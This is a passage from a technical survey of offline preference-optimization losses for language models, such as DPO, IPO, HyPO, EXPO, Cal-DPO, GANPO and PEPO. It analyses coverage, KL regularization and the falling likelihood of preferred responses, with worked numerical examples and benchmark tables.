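Wang's APO uses the α-divergence in online training, where the model keeps generating new responses. It starts with α near 0.9, to cover all the good responses, and moves toward 0.35 only while the policy is both confident and improving. When used to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, APO performed about as well as the methods it was compared with. Setting α below about 0.3 made the policy's entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward. The best α in f-PO's Pythia experiments was 0.1, well below this threshold, so a value that suits smoothed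 pairs may work poorly in online training with a sharper target.

Another line of work measures a divergence between preferred and rejected responses. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) describes a loss whose minimum is −D_f(D⁺‖D⁻), where D⁺ and D⁻ are the distributions of good and bad responses, and extends the idea to reinforcement learning. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to ranked lists. In these methods, f determines how training scores the contrast between good and bad responses rather than the policy's distance from π*, so f-PO's guarantee about a common optimum does not apply.

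Researchers on image generation have not settled on a direction for the KL divergence either. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* uses reverse KL, while *FlowCPO* (2026) uses a forward KL objective with both the preferred and rejected samples from fixed pairs. *FlowCPO* trains flow models, which generate images by transforming random noise step by step.

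## Why the constraint reaches only responses in the data

The losses described so far differ in how far they separate a pair of responses, but they all use only responses in the dataset, and only the differences between those responses' log-ratios. A pairwise loss therefore doesn't determine how much total probability the policy gives to the dataset's responses, or how the policy divides the rest among all other responses. SLiC's supervised term, which isn't pairwise, partly makes up for the reliance on differences.

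### Two policies with the same loss

Let the reference give three responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and let the data contain only comparisons of A with B. The loss is lowest when the margin of A over B is 2 nats. (This is the case for DPO at β = 1 if 88% of raters prefer A, and for IPO at β = 0.5 if all of them do.)

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | Reverse KL to the reference |
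|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.793 | 0.107 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Second trained policy | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.79 |

Both trained policies minimize the loss. The second assigns 90% of the probability to C, which no rater compared with anything, and produces the preferred response A only a fifth as often as the reference does. An explicit KL penalty would differ between the two policies. Among policies with a 2-nat margin, reverse KL reaches its minimum of 0.29 when C has a probability of about 0.13.

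In this example, reverse KL cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, because the reference gives C a probability of 0.10. If that probability were one in a million, the limit would be 13.8 nats, and if it were zero, there would be no limit.

Real datasets leave much more of the model's probability unconstrained than this. If a prompt has two responses of 100 tokens each, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the reference model assigns them a combined probability of about 4 × 10^(−22). The loss on that prompt sets a target only for the odds between the two responses.

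A margin of zero on every pair only requires the ratio π_θ/π_ref to be constant across responses that comparisons connect. The policy can therefore still differ from the reference, as the variance form of the μ-weighted squared loss implies. In the example, policy probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give a margin of zero and a reverse KL of 1.76. If the comparisons form several unconnected groups, each group can have its own constant. Zero margins guarantee that the policy equals the reference only if the comparisons connect every response that either can produce.

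### When the squared loss acts like a KL penalty

The μ-weighted squared loss, which smooth offline losses penalize near the reference, does behave like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the right place. Tang and colleagues prove this by comparing gradients. Write L(y) for log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] and s(y) for ∇log π_θ(y). The average of s(y) under π_θ is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The gradient of the KL divergence is therefore

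∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[L(y) s(y)].

Now draw y1 and y2 independently from the current policy, and keep that sampling distribution fixed while differentiating. The gradient of the squared loss is

∇½E[ρ²] = E[(L(y1) − L(y2))(s(y1) − s(y2))] = 2E_{y∼π_θ}[L(y) s(y)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. The two that mix y1 with y2 average to zero, since the draws are independent and s has mean zero, and the other two are equal.

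The squared loss has twice the gradient of the KL divergence. The paper gives the two gradients as equal because its derivation contains a stray factor of ½. A case with two responses confirms this. If the policy gives them probabilities p and 1 − p and their log-ratios differ by Δ, the derivative with respect to the policy's log-odds is p(1 − p)Δ for the KL divergence and 2p(1 − p)Δ for the squared loss. The error affects the strength of the penalty but not its direction.

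Keeping the sampling fixed when taking the gradient matters more. On the policy's own samples, the squared loss equals the variance of the log-ratio, which is zero both when the policy matches the reference and when it always gives the same response. With two responses and a uniform reference, differentiating through the sampling as well would push a response's probability further toward 1 once it exceeded about 0.92.

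Offline regularization therefore differs from a KL penalty because of where the pairs come from. Under the second trained policy in the table, 90% of samples are C, so a gradient step on the KL divergence lowers C's score and raises the other two. An offline loss computed on A and B has no gradient with respect to C's score.

### A shifted distribution and a summarization model

Tang and colleagues built a small example in which the squared loss and the KL divergence behave differently. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by c. The data distribution μ is a mixture of three narrower bell curves at random positions. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared loss also has minima at values of c far from zero. Gradient descent can settle at one of these minima while the KL divergence is still high. The researchers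 found such a case within five random attempts.

For a simpler example, let μ cover only narrow regions around 0 and 0.8, and let c = 0.8. Each region lies under a peak of the reference and a peak of the policy, so the log-ratios there are small and the squared loss is only about 0.08. But the policy's third peak is at 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability, so the reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. The squared loss doesn't include this peak because the data have no samples there.

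The same group then trained a 700-million-parameter language model on human comparisons of summaries and recorded the KL divergence and the squared loss during training. With a large β, the squared loss stayed low and the two quantities rose together, but with a small β, the squared loss grew quickly and tracked the KL divergence much less closely.

Where the relationship was clearest, the squared loss ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, so the KL divergence didn't vary more in relative terms, although Tang and colleagues describe it as varying much more drastically. It was, however, about ten times larger throughout. A squared loss of 3 corresponds to a typical margin of 2.5 nats on the data. At a similar stage, the log probability of the model's own summaries was on average about 32 nats higher under the model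 than under the reference. The model's probabilities can therefore change much more on the responses users would receive than on those in the dataset.

### What the coverage theorems prove

*Coverage* describes how well a data distribution represents the responses that a policy might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* defines two versions for the case where the compared responses come from π_ref:

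- **Global coverage** holds if some constant C satisfies π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every policy π and every response y.
- **Local coverage** requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, and the constant may depend on that divergence.

Global coverage is an extreme requirement. If the policies include ones that always give the same response, π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. For responses of 100 tokens, C would have to be at least the number of possible responses, about 10^470.

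The paper proves that DPO needs this condition by constructing an example in which DPO fails without it. The example has three responses, y1, y2 and y3, and the reference policy gives y3 zero probability. The construction starts from the optimal policy π*, which also never produces y3, then multiplies the probabilities of y1 and y2 by e^(−√ε/β) and gives the remaining probability to y3. The implicit rewards of y1 and y2 are now each wrong by √ε, so the mean squared error on the data is ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

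At β = 0.1, a reward error of only 0.01 still moves 9.5% of the probability to y3. The reverse KL is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Further training would not help, because the rewards for y1 and y2 are wrong by the same amount. The margin between them is the same as under π*, so DPO's loss is already at its minimum.

The construction for IPO uses the same freedom as the example with A, B and C: the loss fixes only the ratio of y1 to y2, so any share of the total can go to y3. (The printed proof has the wrong value for this ratio, but the argument works for any value.)

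A third construction shows that forward KL can be large even when the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward is small. Suppose the implicit reward is too high by n for one response, whose reference probability is 1/n⁴, and correct for all the others. The mean squared error is then 1/n², because the response is so rare in the data. With n = 10, β = 0.1 and equal true rewards, the error is 0.01, but the policy gives almost all its probability to that one response, and the forward KL is about 91 nats.

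A real language model gives every token some probability, so the infinite KL is an idealization, but the finite KL can still be large. If y3 is a gibberish string with a reference probability of e^(−500), moving 9.5% of the policy's probability to it adds about 47 nats to the reverse KL.

Two-stage RLHF avoids this under one extra assumption, which is that the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The exact solution then satisfies

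KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β,

which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Local coverage at that distance is enough to guarantee performance. The shortfall from the optimal policy is at most proportional to the local constant times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error. DPO has a guarantee of the same form, but with the global constant.

RLHF's advantage in this comparison depends mostly on the bounded reward model. If the learned reward for y3 could go to infinity, RLHF would fail on the same example. Assuming a bound is reasonable, since developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO's implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) has no comparable limit for responses outside the data. With bounded rewards, the exact RLHF policy can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^(2R/β). In this example that factor is about 5 × 10^8, which is large but far smaller than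 10^470. Local coverage alone protects less than it may seem to, because a policy only 5 nats from the reference can give a 10% probability to a response that the reference produces e^50 times less often.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) had reached a related conclusion earlier, in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They state informally that DPO converges to π* only with an infinite dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and responses. But they make the same criticism of RLHF with a reward model trained once on fixed data, because that model also performs poorly on responses unlike those in its training data. The two papers are compatible, because a bounded reward limits how far RLHF can drift but doesn't make the reward correct for unfamiliar responses.

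### Does training find the bad solutions?

The constructions for DPO and IPO show that bad policies with a low loss exist, but not that training reaches them. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever return the policy in the counterexample.

The objection is partly right. If the model stores a separate adjustable score for each of A, B and C, a gradient step on the pair raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. When the margin reaches 2 nats, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so C has lost probability. The policy that gives C 90% has the same loss, but training that starts from the reference does not come close to it.

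The result depends on the reference probabilities, however. If the reference instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, the same procedure ends at 0.25, 0.57 and 0.18. C's probability nearly doubles because B's falls by more than A's rises.

*The Importance of Online Data* describes an experiment in which each of 500 responses had its own score and a random reward. The 10,000 comparisons involved only the first half of the responses. Under DPO, the average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about its quality. This is a little surprising, because plain gradient descent from a uniform reference keeps the average score of the compared responses constant, which should lower the probability of the unseen half. A different starting point or an adaptive optimizer could explain the rise.

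### How shared parameters spread the constraint

The main reply to the coverage argument is that a language model uses the same parameters to determine the probabilities of all responses, so a constraint on responses in the data may also restrain responses outside it.

An example from the same paper shows the favourable case. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the rewards and the policy's scores are linear in these features. The true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y1 the best response and contradict the outcome it describes.) The data compare only y1 and y2, and the reference is uniform. Because y2 lies halfway between the other two, learning that y2 beats y1 by some margin also implies that y3 beats y2 by the same margin. At β = 5, DPO's exact solution is:

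| Response | In the data? | True reward | Reference probability | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | Yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| y2 | Yes | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| y3 | No | 10 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

DPO has found the best response without any comparison that includes it. In this setting, the data need not include every response, as long as the features of the compared responses span the feature space. A larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same result. Its comparisons involved only 50 responses and left out the best one, but both DPO and reinforcement learning still raised that response's probability, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

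If the true reward of y3 were −10, the data would be the same, and DPO would still give y3 a probability of 0.64. For example, if raters prefer a paragraph to a single sentence, DPO may train a model to favor ten pages even more. A reward model with the same features would also overrate ten-page answers, but the KL penalty in RLHF would act on those answers once the language model began to produce them.

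### Why both responses can become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. The loss allows this, but that doesn't explain why it happens.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) offered an early explanation in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They treat the ratios x1 = π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) and x2 = π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) as independent variables and differentiate the loss with respect to each. In magnitude, the derivative for x1 is x2/x1 times the derivative for x2, so it is smaller once training has made x1 larger than x2. They conclude that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's.

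This asymmetry depends on the choice of variables. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities have the same size, as the DPO gradient shows. In Feng and colleagues' analysis, the preferred response always gains probability, so the analysis might explain why its probability rises slowly but not why it falls.

Shared parameters can explain the fall. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small training step on the pair changes log π_θ(y_w) in proportion to

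‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l.

The first term is the effect of pushing y_w up, and the second is the side effect of pushing y_l down. The preferred response loses probability when the second term is larger, which can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. If every response had its own score, the expression would equal 1 − π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l), which is never negative. A step on a pair can therefore make the preferred response less likely only because responses share parameters. This fits the finding, cited by Feng and colleagues, that DPO has the most trouble when the two responses are nearly the same text.

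Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) study where the lost probability goes. Their paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, examines what earlier researchers named the squeezing effect. They model the next token as a choice among classes and represent the push against a rejected response as a gradient step with a negative learning rate. In this model, the most probable of the other classes gains the most probability, as in the single-step analysis of DPO described earlier.

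If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, one such step of size 1 against the second token changes them to 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. The third token loses more than half its probability, although the step did not target it. If the third token is the preferred one in the same position, the upward push on it more than makes up for this loss. But the two responses soon diverge, and from then on the upward and downward pushes apply after different preceding text and only partly offset each other.

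Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation by training a classifier on class 0, to imitate SFT, and then pushing down the probability of class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and only class 0 gained. They attribute the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where a negative step makes errors grow fastest. To test this, they used sharpness-aware minimization, which discourages movement in those directions by computing each gradient at slightly perturbed parameters. In GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability. Their theory assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed, which is only approximately true for a model in full training.

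A preferred response's probability sometimes should fall. The optimal policy π* lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z, a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses that gives extra weight to high rewards. In the example with linear features, this threshold is about 6.8, so y2, with a reward of 5.5, should become less likely even though it won most of its comparisons. If the data contain only mediocre responses, a good policy must make all of them less likely. Whether the fall does harm depends on which responses gain probability, which the training loss does not measure.

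### When the network cannot express the optimal policy

Shared parameters also limit which policies a network can express, causing errors that better coverage does not remove. In a one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The uniform reference gives global coverage with C = 3, yet DPO can lower the average reward.

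They point out that the outcome depends on which pairs dominate the data. The following values come from solving the example for each pair at β = 10:

| Most common comparison | θ after DPO | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with third | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| First with second | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Second with third | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

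Only comparisons of the first response with the second improve the penalized objective. Every row has plentiful, accurate labels, so a developer could not detect the problem by checking label quality.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that it is, but the two results do not conflict, because its theorem also assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the data distribution. In the first row, the implicit reward has a mean squared error of 2 even after the best constant shift, though the rewards range only from 1 to 3. The theorem still applies, but this error makes its bound too loose to be useful.

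The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response y in the data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Near the reference policy π_ref, RLHF's solution depends on the reward r only through the average of r(y)∇log π_θ(y) under π_ref. Adding δ to the reward therefore leaves that solution unchanged if the average of δ(y)∇log π_θ(y) is zero, and AuxDPO penalizes deviations from zero.

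In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same δ. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) then split in only one way, into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, plus (2.5, 2.5, 1), which δ absorbs. This gives θ = −0.05, the RLHF solution, regardless of which comparisons are most common, as long as the data connect all three responses.

Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

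The theory may not explain these gains. A large model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities are probably linearly independent. In that case, the condition holds exactly on the training data only when every value of δ is zero, and AuxDPO with a very strong penalty would reduce to DPO. The gains may come from using a weaker penalty, which allows δ to violate the condition.

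Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF more generally. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on which of the two models is too weak:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
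| Policy can express π* | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot express π* | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When the policy is too weak, RLHF can still learn the right reward and then find the best policy available. DPO fits the policy to preferences, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest value. When the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information in its first stage that DPO would keep. If the policy and the reward model are both too weak and can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well.

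Fresh samples do not always improve on offline DPO. Shi and colleagues study online DPO, which addresses the coverage problem directly by drawing new pairs from the current policy during training. They show that it can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO when the policy and reward model are equally limited. But they also construct a case with a weak policy and a perfect reward model in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

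One argument is that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity it needs. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token based on how well the response is likely to turn out. That depends on both the reward and the reference model's behaviour over the remaining tokens, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

This also affects how much data each method needs. In a task with two-token responses, the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, that is a 14-fold difference, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is impractical for large d. The paper's practical estimator has a guarantee of √((k log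 d)/n). This is no better than DPO's rate once n exceeds about d², which is the range where the lower bound for DPO applies.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, but worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, probably because this reward model was the weaker of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a trained reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

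## Methods that add the missing constraint

Pairwise losses don't constrain the total probability the model gives to the responses in the dataset, or how it divides the remaining probability among other responses. The fixes proposed since 2024 add a loss term, or a step during text generation, that depends on one of these. Some methods compute the loss term on newly sampled responses, while others use only the dataset.

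### A KL penalty on the model's own samples

The most direct repair is to restore the penalty that the derivation of DPO removed. *The Importance of Online Data* does this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

L_DPO + λ KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

At each step, the training program computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples a response y from the current model for each prompt and computes

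log π_θ(y) × log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)],

treating the second factor as a constant when it differentiates. The average gradient of this product is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence. The sampled responses need no labels and no reward model.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, two policies had equal DPO loss. Any positive λ favours the one that keeps C rare.

The theory behind HyPO starts from an impractical procedure that restricts DPO to policies whose reverse KL is at most 2R/β. RLHF stays within this limit when its rewards lie between −R and R. Under this restriction, DPO needs only local coverage, as RLHF does. HyPO replaces the hard limit with a penalty on reverse KL, whose weight the developer tunes.

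With a hand-picked λ, the exact minimizer of the combined loss has a KL of at most (log 2)/λ, because the DPO loss is log 2 and the KL is zero at the reference policy. This bound is 69 nats at λ = 0.01, and it doesn't guarantee that the KL stays within the hard limit of 2R/β. If some minimizer of the DPO loss already satisfies the hard limit, the constrained problem needs no penalty, so a fixed λ keeps the policy closer to the reference than the theory requires.

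The main experiment trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The win rates have standard deviations of up to 2.5 points, so the reduction in KL is much clearer than the gain in quality. Even HyPO's KL was large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. When training continued for five passes through the data, HyPO's KL grew less than DPO's. Reinforcement learning still achieved higher win rates in a comparable setup.

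On general chat, training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO does without the reward model and the value network that reinforcement learning usually needs. But it generates text throughout training, which takes the extra computation that offline losses were meant to avoid.

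### A penalty on samples from the reference

Explicit preference optimization (EXPO) needs only samples from π_ref, which a developer can generate once, before training. Hu and colleagues propose two versions. The compositional loss is

E[log(1 + π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w))] − λ E_{y∼π_ref}[log π_θ(y)].

The preference term is the DPO loss at β = 1 without the reference model. Its minimizer is π_BT, the policy that reproduces the distribution of human preferences. The other term is the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), up to a constant. It regularizes the policy much as SLiC's supervised term does, but uses unlabelled samples from the reference model instead of target texts.

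As λ goes from zero to infinity, the minimizer moves from π_BT to π_ref, so this loss meets the strong interpolation criterion that DPO and IPO fail. EXPO also leaves a reference that already matches the raters unchanged at every λ, whereas DPO raised a correct ratio of 3:1 to 9:1. A single label no longer drives the preferred response's probability to 1. With two responses, a uniform reference, a unanimous label and λ = 0.05, that probability ends at 0.976.

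EXPO's weakness is the direction of its KL. In the earlier example, where the policy moves 9.5% of its probability to a gibberish string, the reverse KL rises by about 47 nats but the forward KL rises by only 0.1. HyPO uses the reverse KL and samples from the policy, so about one sample in ten would be gibberish and would produce a strong corrective gradient. EXPO uses the forward KL and samples from the reference model, which would never produce the string, and the penalty at λ = 0.05 is 0.005.

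The regression version uses the policy's implied preference, p_θ = π_θ(y_w)/[π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)], and the same quantity for the reference, p_ref. Its loss is

(p_θ − [λ p_ref + 1 − λ])², with λ between 0 and 1.

When the loss is averaged over many raters, the best p_θ is a weighted average of p_ref and the true preference probability. The proof, like IPO's, replaces the unknown probability with individual votes. If λ = 0.2, all raters prefer the same response, and p_ref is 0.5, then the target for p_θ is 0.9.

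This version also meets the strong criterion, but only because the theorem assumes that the pairs come from π_ref and so connect all its responses. The loss depends only on the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's, so on the A, B and C data it constrains C's probability no more than DPO does.

The gradient contains the factor p_θ(1 − p_θ), which is almost zero when the log-probabilities of two responses differ by 40 nats, as those of long responses easily can. The model would barely learn from such a pair, even if it ranked the responses wrongly. The regression version still did well on real data, possibly because many pairs start less than 40 nats apart or because the code rescales the log-probabilities.

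Hu and colleagues first tested EXPO on three responses with true preference shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ close to zero, EXPO reproduced the shares, while DPO, IPO and f-DPO all collapsed onto the top response. They then trained Llama-3-8B and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 14.6 | 16.7 |
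| EXPO, regression | 14.6 | 20.3 |

EXPO beats DPO only after the length correction. This comparison also omits the compositional version, which has a penalty on the reference's own samples. In dialogue tests with Pythia-2.8B, both the regression and compositional versions beat DPO and IPO and gave slightly more varied answers. On average, 35% of word pairs were distinct with the compositional loss, 33% with the regression loss and 29% with DPO.

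### Fixing the scale of the implicit reward

Cal-DPO leaves sampling out entirely and targets the fall in probability of preferred responses. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response its own target. Writing L_w and L_l for the log-ratios log[π_θ/π_ref] of the two responses, so that ρ = L_w − L_l, the loss is

−log σ(ρ) + (L_w − 1/(2β))² + (L_l + 1/(2β))².

A little algebra shows what the squared terms add:

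(L_w − 1/(2β))² + (L_l + 1/(2β))² = ½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(L_w + L_l)².

Cal-DPO's margin term is an IPO loss with a target of 1/β. Its other term penalizes the sum of the log-ratios, which no pairwise loss constrains. At β = 0.1, if both responses have become a million times less probable than their targets, the IPO gradient is still zero, but Cal-DPO pushes each log-probability back up with a gradient of magnitude 27.6.

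However, the targets are hard to justify in absolute terms. At β = 0.1 they are +5 and −5 nats. If half of the reference's responses became e^5 times more likely and half e^5 times less likely, the probabilities would sum to about 74 instead of 1. The optimal policy π* avoids this through its normalizing constant, which Cal-DPO omits. Cal-DPO therefore also raises the probability of mediocre preferred responses that π* would make less likely.

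Xiao and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their experiments, which makes the targets ±500 nats. The upper target is usually out of reach, because a 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token can gain at most 150 nats before its probability reaches one. At this setting the squared terms act more like a strong push on both responses than a calibration. The push starts in the same direction as DPO's and becomes unequal across the two responses only later. For example, if L_w has fallen to −50 and L_l to −250, the upward push on y_w is more than twice the downward push on y_l.

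That was enough to change the training curves. On UltraFeedback and on summaries, the preferred responses kept gaining probability under Cal-DPO and lost it under DPO. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model also improved on tests of following instructions (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Method | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 21.8 |
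| IPO | 11.5 | 27.1 |
| SLiC | 12.5 | 33.7 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.7 | 34.9 |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics, while Cal-DPO made it better. In mathematics, the preferred response is often the correct answer, so keeping its probability high should help. SLiC's mathematics score was nearly the same as Cal-DPO's, which suggests that other ways of limiting this decline also work.

Xiao and colleagues also state a theorem that their loss, averaged over reference samples, is an upper bound on the reverse KL to π*. The theorem cannot hold without a coverage condition. If all rewards are zero, π* equals π_ref, and a policy that gives 9.5% of its probability to the gibberish string has a loss of about 0.11 but a reverse KL of 47 nats. Cal-DPO fixes the scale on responses in the data but does not determine how the remaining probability is divided.

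### Comparing hidden states instead of probabilities

In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to measuring distance by token probabilities, because phrases like "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens but mean nearly the same thing. Their method, GANPO, instead penalizes changes in the network's internal representations, specifically the vectors in its last layer as it reads a response.

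These vectors have no known probability density, so a KL divergence between them is impractical to compute. GANPO instead trains the policy against a second network, called a discriminator, as in generative adversarial networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's vectors from the reference's, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. GANPO uses separate discriminators for preferred and rejected responses. The total loss is the DPO or SimPO loss plus λ times this adversarial term, with λ = 1 in the experiments.

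Jiang and colleagues prove that if the discriminator can be any function, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions of vectors are identical. The algorithm's discriminators must also separate the policy's vectors on preferred responses from the reference's on rejected ones, and vice versa, so the proof covers a simpler version of the algorithm. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the policy will be good.

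The vectors come only from prompts and responses in the dataset. The constraint may still cover slightly more of the model's behavior than a log-ratio does, because the last-layer vector determines the probabilities of every possible next token, including those that would depart from the recorded response. But the discriminator compares whole distributions and averages over each response, so it doesn't prevent any particular vector from changing.

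The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were modest. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Base loss | Gemma 2 2B, alone | With GANPO | Llama 3 8B, alone | With GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| SimPO | 36.0 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

GANPO did not improve on DPO on Gemma when it used either of two simpler discriminators, so its gains depend on a fairly strong one. Sampling at high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, provides better evidence for the method. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, DPO's accuracy on IFEval fell by nearly 20%, and GANPO's fell less. This suggests that GANPO makes the model more stable after an unusual token.

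GANPO does not seem to keep the policy closer to the reference in the sense used so far. Its margins were larger than those of DPO and SimPO throughout training, which is odd for a regularizer. Training with GANPO took about 4% to 5% longer than with DPO alone, but 34% to 50% longer than with SimPO alone, which does not need a reference model in memory.

### Pessimism about responses the data do not settle

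Another approach is to be pessimistic about any response whose quality the data leave uncertain. RPO takes this approach, since its supervised anchor is derived from a pessimistic choice of reward. χPO, a 2024 method from Huang and colleagues, does too, and it penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the reference. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, that response contributes about 1,000 times its probability under the policy to the chi-squared divergence, but only 6.9 times that probability to the reverse KL.

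The aim of such methods is a guarantee that depends on *single-policy coverage*. For a competing policy π, the relevant coefficient is

C = Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y),

averaged over prompts. If the competitor always gives one response, and that response makes up 5% of the data, C is 20. The data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match.

χPO's guarantee assumes that π_ref generated the data, and RPO's assumes a known baseline that the data cover well. UltraFeedback breaks the first assumption, since its responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove the need to know μ. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

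1. Split the preference data into L separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part with a slightly shifted DPO loss, −log σ(βρ + s), where s > 0 reduces the margin needed to fit a preference. The models share one frozen network and differ only in small added sets of weights.
3. When answering, give each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it.

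Suppose two models give A, B and C probabilities of (0.35, 0.05, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The minimums are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. C loses most of its probability because only one model favours it. To sample from this distribution without summing over all responses, the program draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's own probability. Here it would accept 45% of draws. (The full rule also puts the models' scores on a common scale using other comparisons for the same prompt, which a developer cannot do for a new prompt. The version in the main experiments omits this step.)

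For a finite number of prompts |X| and responses |A|, with true rewards between 0 and R, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO falls short of any competitor by at most about √(C e^R |X||A|²/N) after N comparisons. The data needed to reach a given accuracy then grow as follows, when C is unknown:

| Method | What the developer must know | Data needed, up to common factors |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | Nothing about μ | C e^R \|X\|\|A\|² |
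| χPO | μ, which must equal π_ref | C² e^(4R) \|X\|\|A\| |
| RPO | A baseline policy that the data cover | C⁴ e^(4R) \|X\|\|A\| |

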